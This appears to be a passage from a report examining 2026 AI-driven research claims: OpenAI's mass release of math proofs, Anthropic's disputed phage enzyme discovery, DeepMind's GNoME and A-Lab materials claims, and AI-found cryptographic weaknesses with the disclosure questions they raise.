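
News reports gave different totals. Palazzolo, in *How OpenAI Beat Math*, counted 722 papers, as did Leech and colleagues. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarises a report in The Verge, gives 719. Signal Desk also notes that OpenAI had removed three papers by 8 October because of a sign error, which almost certainly explains the difference. The figure of 372 is the number of problems, and there are nearly two papers per problem.

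OpenAI said it had formalised 300 main results in Lean, covering 42% of the 719 papers. The share of problems with a complete formal solution, out of 372, could be higher or lower, depending on how the formalised papers are spread among the problems. According to Leech and colleagues, nobody had confirmed as of 10 October that the formal statements matched the original problems.

OpenAI classed only 63% of the 372 results, or about 234, as full solutions. It classed another 27%, or about 100, as solutions of special cases, and the remaining tenth presumably contains other kinds of progress. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the results "either resolve or make substantial progress on" open problems.

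OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, so the success rate is about 9.3% if all 372 results count and 5.9% if only full solutions do. Either figure would be remarkable for problems that specialists had failed to solve, although some of the 4,000 had probably received much more attention than others.

Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%. The two rates almost certainly do not describe the same problems judged in the same way, because 45% of 4,000 is 1,800, nearly five times as many results as OpenAI released. The earlier figure may have come from a smaller or easier set, more computing power per problem, or a looser definition of success. Without the list of problems behind the 45%, readers can't conclude that the model got worse or meaningfully average the two rates. Anyone who heard only the first figure would have expected the model to solve nearly half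 of the open problems it tried, but on the larger set it made progress on fewer than one in ten.

The method was much simpler than the one OpenAI had used on Navier–Stokes, which involved about 10,000 agents working together. OpenAI said that almost every October result came from one agent given one prompt, and that the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues put that very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result. If the failed attempts cost about the same as the successful ones, the whole effort cost between $400,000 and $4 million. That is about $1,100 to $11,000 for each of the 372 results, less than many universities spend on a graduate student in a year.

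OpenAI stated that the zeta result did not come from the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it needed far more than three hours of computing. The most famous result and the low average price therefore come from different procedures, and a headline that combined them would be misleading.

### The release measured against the advice

The table compares OpenAI's release with AGMAI's recommendations, based mainly on what Leech and colleagues found in the repository.

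| AGMAI's advice | What OpenAI did on 6 October | Followed? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop trying advanced problems on unreleased models | Used an internal model | No |
| Release significant results as soon as possible | Published a week after the advice | Yes |
| Cite the sources of ideas and write ordinary, readable papers | Drew on papers that Sauer recognised in two solutions; the rest need specialists in each field to check them | Unclear |
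| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository, with a public history of corrections | Only the record of changes |
| Publish prompts, reasoning, time and cost for each result | Gave prompts and summaries of the attempts for ten proofs, and an average computing time | In small part |
| Formalise as far as possible | Released Lean proofs for about 42% of the papers | Partly |
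| Give the number of failures and explain the choice of problems | Disclosed that it had tried about 4,000 | The number, at least |

The most surprising omission is the unpublished prompts, because if one agent and one prompt produced almost every result, publishing the rest should have taken very little work. Leech and colleagues also object that OpenAI called its ten summaries "reasoning traces", a term that normally means the model's actual working. AGMAI had asked only for a summary, so OpenAI met the request for those ten proofs, but the label was misleading.

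OpenAI recorded its corrections publicly in its own repository, and on 10 October the history showed three withdrawn papers and 14 repaired ones. But OpenAI can delete or reorganise the repository at any time, so a mathematician who cites a paper there has no guarantee that it will still be there in ten years. According to a reader's comment under an essay by Gary Marcus, the mathematician Bryna Kra objected to "math by tweet and math by press release".

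On the first row, the Association for Human Mathematics argues that OpenAI ignored the "central premise" of AGMAI's position by using an internal model (AHM, 2026). The accusation is partly unfair for this release, because OpenAI already had many results when it consulted AGMAI, whose first task was to advise on how to publish them. A request not to produce those results would have come too late. Some of the work may have been done after the consultation, since the zeta manuscript is dated 30 September, but the model may have found that proof earlier.

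### Whether to release everything at once

Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, complained on 7 October that OpenAI had revealed almost nothing about its method and that the report "would never pass peer review". Readers did not know how the model was designed or trained, or whether it had repeatedly tested its ideas in Lean. The system might be a step toward general intelligence, or a clever use of Lean and artificial training data that worked only in fields where a computer can check the answers.

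Marcus, who was writing in a hurry before a flight, was wrong that "we know nothing about the failure rate", because the count of about 4,000 attempts gives at least an overall rate. He was right about the method, and right that proving many theorems is little evidence of how well a model does other work. More than half of the papers came without a Lean proof, which is slight evidence against his second explanation, since a system that could work only by checking each step in Lean would have produced formal proofs for nearly all of them. But OpenAI could still have relied heavily on Lean during training.

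Marcus published remarks by Terence Tao below his own. Tao considers a proof unfinished until a human can explain it. By that standard, much of what OpenAI released on 6 October was unfinished, regardless of how many of the theorems are true.

AHM went further, denying that the release advanced mathematics at all. It called the release "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. People widely mocked one sentence in its statement, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done". Aaronson compared it to G. H. Hardy asking the self-taught genius Ramanujan who had told him to prove all those identities. Aaronson still thought mathematicians should keep pressing AI companies to behave better, and he cared most about whether the companies slow down and work out alignment.

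There is a reasonable case for releasing everything at once. OpenAI had said that it had many results without saying which, so each week of delay left researchers wondering whether OpenAI had already solved the problem they were working on. A doctoral student could have spent the autumn on one of the 372. Early publication also lets people build on the work. Four other papers in the release cited the zeta result, and by 10 October mathematicians had posted a paper following it up. AGMAI had asked for speed, and it allowed companies to publish before formalising a proof if waiting would cause an unacceptable delay.

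The burden falls on the people who have to check the work. More than 400 of the papers had no complete Lean proof, and some depend on one another. One of the most important papers concerns Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. The paper deals with the same question for solutions in fractions. It is only 62 pages long, but it relies on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed by 10 October. A serious mistake in either would leave a gap in the proof. Three papers were removed at once because of the sign error, which suggests that this risk is real, although it is too early to estimate an error rate from corrections made in the first four days.

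These arguments conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI could have published the list of solved problems and every finished manuscript immediately, marked the unformalised ones as provisional, and named the results each paper depends on. Researchers would then have known at once which problems to stop working on and which proofs not to rely on yet.

### Whether later releases followed the advice

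OpenAI's next large release came on 26 October and was much smaller. It covered three subjects: the local smoothing conjecture and its consequences, including the Kakeya conjecture about the space needed to turn a needle; the Exponential Time Hypothesis, about how long computers need to solve certain logic problems; and the existence of quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that binds quarks. OpenAI wrote in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that it was changing its release process in response to feedback. It had asked outside experts to be "shepherds" and organise groups to study each result, and the experts recommended a different way to release the work in each field.

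This was closer to AGMAI's advice than the October mass release had been. Specialists influenced how their own field received a result, and there were few enough results for groups to study each one properly. However, OpenAI chose the shepherds, while AGMAI wanted mathematicians to direct the work of understanding the results and independent institutions to decide how to spend any money.

OpenAI also described the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". This was a more modest claim than announcing a finished advance, and OpenAI conceded much of AGMAI's argument by implying that people still had to understand the results. But scientists who publish raw data normally describe the instrument that produced the data and how they used it. For an internal model, that would mean publishing the prompts and the number of attempts, as Woit had proposed in September.

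OpenAI's model found the local smoothing proof on 18 October, and the company had a Lean version the next day. It published both versions eight days after the discovery. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis also came with a Lean proof. By then OpenAI was publishing formal proofs with its headline results, which is easier to do for three subjects than for 372 problems.

The dates also strengthen AHM's complaint. On 6 October OpenAI could say that it was publishing results it already had, but the local smoothing proof came nearly three weeks after AGMAI had asked companies to stop trying such problems on unreleased models. OpenAI had received the request and carried on. Anthropic also carried on, publishing a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis whose central algorithm an internal Claude model had found on 16 October. While the two companies are racing each other, neither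 is likely to stop just because mathematicians ask.

On 5 November, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) complained that the company's lack of transparency was "still causing problems", two months after its first advances. Later that month, OpenAI introduced two programmes for scientists. The first was a science blog. In *Our new blog for science*, OpenAI promised practical guidance on how to check AI-assisted work and "where a method falls short". That could be useful, but the blog is another outlet that the company controls, whereas AGMAI had asked for independent repositories.

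The second was free access to ChatGPT for up to 200,000 researchers. OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists* explains that this expanded a pilot that had begun in July, before AGMAI existed. The next round offered 50,000 grants, first come, first served, each covering a researcher and up to two collaborators. By default, OpenAI does not train its models on data that researchers share through the programme, which is a sensible safeguard after the Navier–Stokes dispute. But the grants are for ChatGPT Plus, which anyone can buy, and not for the internal model behind the October results, so they only partly address AGMAI's concern about access.

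OpenAI's next major result in topology also came from an internal model. In six papers dated 4 December, the model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that the main result has a Lean proof. So OpenAI was still formalising its most important results, as AGMAI had recommended, and finding them with models other mathematicians could not use.

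## Anthropic's enzyme discovery and other claims that no proof checker can settle

By the autumn of 2026, checks with the proof checker Lean had settled whether most of the headline theorems were true, so mathematicians could argue about credit and conduct instead. Biologists had no comparable way to check Anthropic's announcement on 23 September that Claude had found a new enzyme system in viruses. Nobody knew what the system did, and within days a biologist said his team already knew the system existed.

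### What the agents found

The viruses are bacteriophages (phages), which infect bacteria. The enzyme is a reverse transcriptase, which copies RNA into DNA. Bacteria often use such enzymes to defend against phages. In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Anthropic compares its find to CRISPR, a bacterial immune system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. A CRISPR array is a row of identical DNA repeats separated by DNA fragments from past viruses. The bacterium copies the array into short RNAs, which guide cutting proteins to any virus with a matching sequence.

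Anthropic named its enzyme system array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ART. It consists of the gene for the enzyme, a partner gene beside it, and an array with 3 to 21 copies of a short repeat. According to *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026), none of the arrays has the *cas* genes that CRISPR systems carry nearby. ART resembles CRISPR in its layout, but nobody has shown that it works in a similar way.

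Anthropic's scientists tested part of the system in the laboratory and found that the array produces a set of distinct short RNAs. In data that other researchers had published on one phage, up to 8% of the viral RNA present 15 minutes after infection came from the array. That is a lot for DNA with no function, so the array probably matters to the phage. But the team acknowledges in its preprint, which had not been peer reviewed, that it has not shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on these RNAs. The main evidence that the three parts form one system is that they sit next to each other.

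Some early coverage claimed more than the evidence supported. *Anthropic AI Is Teaching Itself Biology. Now It’s Made Its First Discovery* (2026), an excerpt on the Society of Environmental Journalists' website, describes "enzymes that work in a new way", although Anthropic had not shown that they work at all.

### Whether a pattern counts as a discovery

The biologist Lucas Harrington objected in a widely shared post that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the cluster does. The chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post. Newsroom America's *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the magazine also denied that Anthropic's finding was a discovery. The magazine accepted, however, that narrowing 200,000 candidates to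 a few is legitimate scientific work, and that it was notable for a general-purpose chatbot to have done it.

The history of CRISPR supports both sides. Japanese researchers described the strange repeats in 1987, an experiment showed in 2007 that they help bacteria resist phages, and gene editing followed about five years later. People credit the 1987 team with discovering the repeats, so Harrington's standard is stricter than the one biologists apply to their own past. But nobody in 1987 could have known that the repeats would matter, and most unexplained patterns in DNA never lead to anything comparable. By comparing ART to CRISPR, Anthropic invites readers to value ART for what biologists learned about a different system decades after its discovery.

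Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more careful, writing that the system's "biotechnological utility (if any)" was not yet clear. Feng Zhang of MIT, a CRISPR pioneer who read the preprint before the announcement, was quoted in Anthropic's post calling the finding "genuinely intriguing" and thought it deserved further study. His assessment fit the evidence better than the title did. As of early October, the function was still unknown.

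### How much people guided the search

Anthropic's scientists gave Claude a single brief to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. For each task, one Claude Mythos 5 agent planned and carried out the work and another reviewed it. Agents could also open new tasks. Over 21.5 hours, they recovered about 200,000 clusters of these enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and filed 19 reports for people to read.

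The discovery of ART began when one agent, reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme, noted a repeating pattern that it could see "by eye". Before filing a report, it counted the repeats, checked whether they matched any known system and looked for earlier papers on them. This is the best evidence that Claude worked independently, because the brief asked for enzymes and their partners, but the agent followed up something else that looked odd.

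Bot Mutiny's blog post *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) points out that the figures differ between the company's documents. The announcement gives 950 agents and 21 hours, and the preprint gives 949 agent sessions and 21.5 hours. These differences are just rounding, but the word "agents" is more likely to mislead, since a session is one run of the same model and far fewer than 950 may have been running at any moment.

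The announcement and the preprint differ more importantly on what people did. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that its scientists' "involvement was limited to the initial prompt and the lab work". The preprint describes two phases. Claude ran the search alone in the first, but in the second "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". Directing an analysis is neither prompting nor lab work, so the announcement left out a real human contribution. Somebody also had to pick ART out of the 19 reports, which takes judgement about what is new and worth months of laboratory time. Amodei's description of the system as found "mostly, though not entirely, by Claude" is fairer.

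People may also have helped before the search began. Anthropic says in the same post that one team works on everything from training Claude in biology to running experiments. If that team taught the model how specialists look for such systems, some of the team's expertise was already in the model when they wrote the brief. In that case, "only high-level direction from our scientists" would describe those 21 hours rather than the whole project, though the search would be no less useful. Anthropic edited the post on 7 October, after two weeks of criticism, and kept the phrase.

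The claim of autonomy spread easily. In *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, Bassi (2026) wrote in Smithsonian Magazine that the work was a major advancement because the AI had made the discovery mostly on its own. To judge the size of the advance, a biologist would want to know what happened to the other 18 reports. If most of them described real and unfamiliar systems, Claude is a very productive assistant, but if most were errors or already in the literature, each good lead takes a lot of checking.

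### The Copenhagen team's unpublished work

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen who co-wrote a survey of the field, *Prokaryotic reverse transcriptases* (2021), said that ART matched his own team's work. His account appeared in a New York Times article that The Irish Times republished as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). He said that his team had come across the enzymes in 2022 in jumbo phages, which have unusually large genomes, and had nicknamed them "jumbotrons". The team had known about the repeats for more than a year but had not published anything. Mestre later called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding", according to Hunt's CNN report, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026).

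Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told The New York Times that "many of us know about these systems". Anthropic replied that it was not aware of any published work describing ART. It had already acknowledged in its announcement that earlier studies had identified the underlying enzyme, and Amodei mentioned a Stanford team that had found a somewhat similar system. These statements could all be true, because biologists often study a system for years before they publish, and several laboratories could have known about ART without describing it in print. Priority usually goes to whoever publishes first, which here was Anthropic. But a reader who learns that Claude has discovered something will probably assume that nobody knew about it.

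Mestre's team regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished information with it. He was also concerned that "this information was used to train future versions of the models". He stopped using Claude, although he did not allege that Anthropic had deliberately copied his work. According to Hunt, he thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested.

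Anthropic answered that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts" and that its molecular biology team has no access to them. This is much firmer than OpenAI's first answer when Tristan Buckmaster asked about his Codex sessions, but outsiders can't verify it. In August 2025 Anthropic had changed its consumer terms so that it could train models on the chats of users who allowed it. The denial is therefore about what the company did in this case, since its terms alone would not have ruled out such training. The statement about access also matters because the same team helps to train Claude in biology.

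The overlap itself is weak evidence of a leak, because the phage sequences are in public databases and anyone who looks beside the right gene can find the repeats. Two careful searches for unusual reverse transcriptases could easily end at the same place. An overlap is more suspicious in mathematics, when two people choose the same unusual approach to a problem that can be attacked in many ways. If the agents could find the repeats from public data, they would not have needed a hint from a specialist either, which weakens Mestre's preferred explanation. The log of the session that found the repeats could help settle whether they had such a hint, because it would record what the agent had in front of it. It could not show whether training had made the agent more inclined to look there.

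### Google DeepMind's crystals and the Berkeley robots

A dispute over new materials shows what can happen to such a claim once specialists have had time to examine it. On 29 November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that an AI system called GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures. About 381,000 of these were the most stable, which made them the most promising to make. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant and colleagues, 2023) counts a crystal as stable if calculations show that no competing arrangement or mixture of the same elements has lower energy. Researchers previously knew of about 48,000 stable crystals. DeepMind titled its announcement "Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning" and compared the result to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge.

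Such a calculation gives a chemist a reason to try making a crystal, but it does not provide a recipe or show that the crystal is useful. DeepMind's strongest evidence was that other laboratories had independently made 736 of the stable structures, which suggests that the method finds real materials. That is about 0.2% of the 381,000, but it is not a success rate, because nobody had tried to make most of the rest.

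On the same day, a team at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and partners including DeepMind published results from the A-Lab, where robots mix powders, heat them and analyse the products. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski and colleagues, 2023) reported that the A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds (71%) in 17 days. The two papers seemed complementary, with one AI predicting new materials and another making them.

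Chemists raised doubts within days. The robots identified their products by X-ray diffraction, in which a powder scatters X-rays into a pattern of peaks that depends on how its atoms are arranged. When a compound contains two metals, each metal has its own fixed positions in an ordered crystal, while in a disordered one the two share the same positions at random. The main peaks can look almost identical, and only a few faint extra peaks reveal the order. The computer predictions assumed order because disorder takes a lot of computing power to calculate. So a robot could make a disordered compound that chemists had known for years, detect the expected main peaks and record the compound as new.

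In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman and colleagues (2024) examined 43 products, two more than the headline figure, and concluded that this had happened repeatedly. About two-thirds were probably known disordered versions of the predicted compounds. The team also found errors in how the software had fitted the diffraction patterns, and judged that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, replied that a person could analyse the samples better than the software had, but that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. This is a reasonable defence of the robots, but it doesn't justify the word "novel" in the A-Lab paper's title. It also concedes a fault in the autonomy, because the automated analysis was part of what the paper was demonstrating.

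DeepMind's predictions held up better, though they proved much less exciting. In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri (2024), materials scientists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, found "scant evidence" of any compound that was new, credible and useful. Many entries were trivial variations on known materials, and more than 18,000 contained scarce radioactive elements, which makes a practical use very unlikely. DeepMind said it stood by its paper and that scientists had already made hundreds of the predicted materials. A list of 381,000 candidates can save chemists a great deal of work even if most of the entries are dull, but it is not a list of discovered materials.

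### Why these claims take longer to correct

Anyone can check a Lean proof by rerunning it on a computer, but checking claims about ART requires laboratory experiments. To learn whether its enzyme works, a laboratory would have to purify it, mix it with RNA and look for DNA copies. It would also have to repeat the test with a disabled version of the enzyme, in case something else in the tube had made the copies. To learn what ART does for the phage, researchers could delete the array and see whether the phage becomes worse at infecting bacteria.

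Even then, the answer might not be clear. If a phage without the array infects bacteria just as well, ART may still matter in another bacterial species or against a rival virus that was absent from the experiment, whereas a single counterexample disproves a mathematical conjecture. The A-Lab's critics had an easier job because they only had to reinterpret existing diffraction patterns. Their full analysis still appeared more than three months after the original paper, when the announcement had already spread worldwide.

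Novelty is also harder to check when the earlier work is unpublished. In the dispute over the ten Erdős problems, the earlier proofs were in print, whereas Mestre's evidence would be in drafts, data files and emails. His team's dated conversations with Claude might also help, if the team kept them. The team could publish such records to show that it knew about ART before Anthropic's search, but that would take more work than pointing to a 1961 paper.

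Usefulness takes the longest to establish. Somebody has to make a predicted crystal, measure its properties and show that it beats a cheaper material that factories already use. Laboratories will never test most of DeepMind's list, so critics can only sample it and judge whether the entries look promising. A biological system like ART could go unexplained for twenty years and then become important, as CRISPR did, or it could interest only phage researchers.

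Autonomy, at least, is no harder to document in biology than in mathematics. Anthropic partly documented it in its preprint, which is how outsiders know that people directed the second phase. Harrington suggested that companies should set a high bar for AI discoveries now, so that people appreciate it when an AI does find a fundamentally new biological mechanism. Anthropic would have lost little by calling ART a "candidate" system until an experiment showed the enzyme working.

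## Cryptographic weaknesses: announcing a result while withholding it

In the disputes over mathematics and biology, critics mostly wanted companies to publish more, but in cryptography attackers can also use a full account of a discovery as instructions. Between July and December 2026, Anthropic made three announcements about weaknesses that its researchers had found with Claude or while testing unreleased models. It published the first two results in full. It made the third announcement jointly with OpenAI and withheld almost all of that result.

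Secure internet traffic depends on public-key cryptography, which lets strangers agree on secret keys and sign messages. Each system relies on a mathematical problem that seems very hard to solve. Nobody has proved that any of these problems is hard, so cryptographers trust a system when many people have tried and failed to break it. A large enough quantum computer could break the two most common kinds, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, but nobody has built one yet. To prepare for one, NIST, the US standards agency, has approved replacements known as post-quantum cryptography, which organisations are slowly adopting.

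| | HAWK, 28 July | Lattice papers, 30 November | Joint statement, 5 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who heard early | The designers, in June; US officials and industry partners also saw advance copies | Several outside cryptographers, on 16 November | The US government |
| What was published | Papers, working code and the cost | Four papers with machine-checked proofs | A short statement with no algorithm, method or exact dates |
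| Who checked it | Academics beforehand, and a cryptographer within hours of release | A panel of cryptographers, and NIST | US and British agencies, which gave no technical reasons |
| What followed | The designers withdrew HAWK the next day | The panel advised organisations to keep adopting the new standards | Both companies brought forward their own upgrades |

### HAWK, a scheme that nobody was using

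HAWK is a digital signature scheme, used to prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. It was a candidate for a NIST standard and had survived two years of expert review. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, took about 60 hours and $100,000 to find an attack that roughly halves HAWK's key strength. For the smallest version, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys were still impractical to attack.

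Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June. On 28 July it released its paper and code, and a researcher posted the attack to NIST's public mailing list. A cryptographer confirmed the result within about five hours, and the designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the post, according to Qtonic Quantum's newsletter *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS* (2026). Qtonic Quantum warns that the 17 hours don't show how long it took to evaluate the attack, since the designers had already had it for weeks.

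This kind of attack is unusually easy to check. Matthew Green (2026) explains in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* that anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers a key. Anthropic's other result that day was harder to verify. It is a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data, but still needs about 2^89 operations, so nobody can run it. Two Anthropic researchers spent nearly a month convincing themselves that it was correct.

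The HAWK attack built on earlier human work. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) quotes Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, as saying that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. Daan van Gent, who had been working towards an attack with a colleague, thought only a modest step was missing. A person reached similar results later that week, possibly helped by knowing that an attack existed. HAWK can still be made secure with longer keys, but then it loses the efficiency that was its main attraction.

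Anthropic disclosed a good deal about how it got these results. It gave the cost of each and, for AES, published the main prompts and a record of Claude's reasoning at the key step. It did this two months before AGMAI asked companies for this kind of information. The weakness in HAWK was easy to disclose because the scheme had known designers to warn and no users to protect. Anthropic ended its post by asking what researchers should do if a model broke a system that people relied on. It thought academia, government and industry should all help answer that question.

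### The lattice papers and a panel of cryptographers

The four papers of 30 November concern lattices, which are regular grids of points in spaces with hundreds of dimensions or more. Two of NIST's post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on problems about lattices with extra algebraic structure. One paper describes a new quantum attack on problems of this type. The other three support the security of some lattice systems.

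Machine-checked proofs could establish that the theorems were true, but not whether anybody's data was at risk. Anthropic had shared the results two weeks earlier with members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) describes as a newly formed panel of 21 experts. The panel found in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the new attack needs vastly more computation against the current standards than the best earlier attacks, which were already far out of reach. Even 2^1000 quantum operations would be much too few to break the smallest versions of those standards this way.

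An attack can be a theoretical advance and still be worse in practice, because the theory describes how the number of steps grows as the problem gets larger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old attack takes 2^n steps on a problem of size n and a new one takes 2^(100 × (log₂ n)²). At n = 256, the old attack takes 2^256 steps and the new one takes 2^6400. The new attack takes fewer steps only when n passes about 20,000. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep the relevant size fixed at 256 and gain strength in a different way, so even their strongest versions get no closer to the sizes at which the new attack would be faster.

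CIRG expected the attack to improve, and Anthropic said that the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. Both still supported the move to post-quantum systems. CIRG argued that the older systems would fall to a much smaller quantum computer than the new attack requires. It also asked AI companies to report what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort each had taken. In mathematics, failed attempts mainly help readers judge how capable the model is, but in cryptography they also give readers more reason to trust a system that has survived a serious attack.

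Anthropic chose who saw the papers early, but the panel published its reasoning and other cryptographers could compare it with the papers. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, a post for the security firm Trail of Bits, Ryan (2026) also concluded that the attack does not break lattice-based cryptography. NIST said on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

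### A warning without an algorithm

By then a much more alarming story had overshadowed the papers. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for codebreaking and protecting classified systems, told the owners of those systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces the warning, which describes the discoveries, together with the existing concern about quantum computers, as "a significant threat". On the same day the NSA and two other US bodies said jointly that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, endorsed the call for faster upgrades.

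The two official messages are compatible, although The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile them. Adversaries can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them years later, so a government that must keep secrets for decades has to act long before an attack becomes practical. Most readers could not be expected to work that out from two press releases. Edoardo Persichetti, a researcher in mathematical cryptography, told Paoletto in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare".

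The timing added to the confusion, because within three days the public heard of both a theoretical attack on the new encryption and secret discoveries about the old. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) points out that NIST's expression of confidence appears to concern only Anthropic's published research. Anyone who took it as reassurance about the secret discoveries misread it.

People with partial information filled the gap. Soghoian collects their remarks:

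- Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected.
- Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, studied which methods the NSA wanted removed and inferred that the discovery might be an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer.
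- Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer, had heard from a source he considered reliable that one of these curves, P-256, was "broken", and noted that cryptographers use the word differently from most people.
- Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advice.

Cryptographers call a system broken when an attack beats its intended strength, even if nobody could carry the attack out. The best published method against a 256-bit curve takes about 2^128 steps, so a new method that takes 2^100 steps would break the curve in this sense, as would one that takes 2^80. An attacker who can perform a billion billion steps a second would need about 40,000 years to run the first method and two weeks to run the second, so only the second would be an emergency.

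On 5 December the companies confirmed that the discoveries were theirs. In *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they wrote that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses have always existed, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies had consulted the government about "what to disclose and when". They are withholding their methods and exact discovery dates, and plan to finish upgrading their own systems in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. According to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048*, the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

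Investors reacted before any of this was clear. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that cryptocurrencies plunged during the week while shares in cybersecurity companies soared. Bitcoin, whose owners authorise payments with elliptic-curve signatures, rose on 5 December from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700. The Rupture Brief reports that it had lost the gain by mid-afternoon. Bitcoin uses a different curve from P-256, so even an accurate rumour about P-256 would not have settled whether Bitcoin was exposed. The price movements show how worried traders were, but they are very weak evidence about the mathematics.

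### Where coordinated disclosure breaks down

Security researchers already have a custom called coordinated disclosure for handling dangerous discoveries. Someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately, and the two agree on a date for publication, often about 90 days away. The maker writes a fix and users install it. The finder then publishes the details so others can check the fix and learn from the mistake. Without a deadline, a company could leave its customers exposed indefinitely.

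The custom worked for HAWK, which a small group of designers could withdraw. Thousands of organisations, however, have built more widely used algorithms into browsers, bank cards, cars and industrial equipment, and privately telling all of them about a weakness would in effect make it public. They cannot repair the mathematics, so they have to replace the algorithm. That takes years, and most would be far from finished when a 90-day deadline expired.

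Replacing a broken key-agreement algorithm also doesn't protect past traffic, because an attacker who recorded it can still read it. By contrast, once users update a faulty program, attackers can no longer exploit the flaw on the updated machines. Signatures are less exposed than key agreement, because a forgery usually has to fool somebody while the old system is still in use.

A short announcement of a cryptographic weakness can also reveal more than one about a flaw in ordinary software. A government that learned which algorithm had failed could use its own models to look for the weakness without seeing any of the proof, much as OpenAI took up the Millennium problems after hearing a rumour. This is a good reason to be careful about naming the algorithm as well as describing the method.

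The United States has a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to reveal security flaws that its agencies find. Soghoian thinks it favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography at all. He also asks whether the NSA, which employs many mathematicians, already knew of these weaknesses and had been exploiting them. There is no public evidence either way. If it did know, disclosing the weaknesses earlier could have given people years to plan an upgrade that they now have to rush.

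### What a government's word can support

An official confirmation is strong evidence when the officials could check the claim and would be unlikely to confirm it if it were false. The NSA's confirmation that the weaknesses exist meets this test well. The agency has the expertise to judge an attack, and it told the owners of classified systems to speed up expensive work. The discoveries did suit its existing policy, since it already wanted those owners to upgrade and President Trump had ordered a faster transition in June. But it is hard to believe that three US agencies and two competing companies invented the weaknesses.

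Britain's confirmation is some evidence that the finding is real, though weaker than a separate discovery would be. Tsai quotes The Register's report that British officials had confirmed a previously undisclosed discovery and saw "no immediate threat". The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) adds that the US had briefed Britain's cyber agency. A second group of experts seems to have accepted the finding, but they may have relied on the same documents as the first group.

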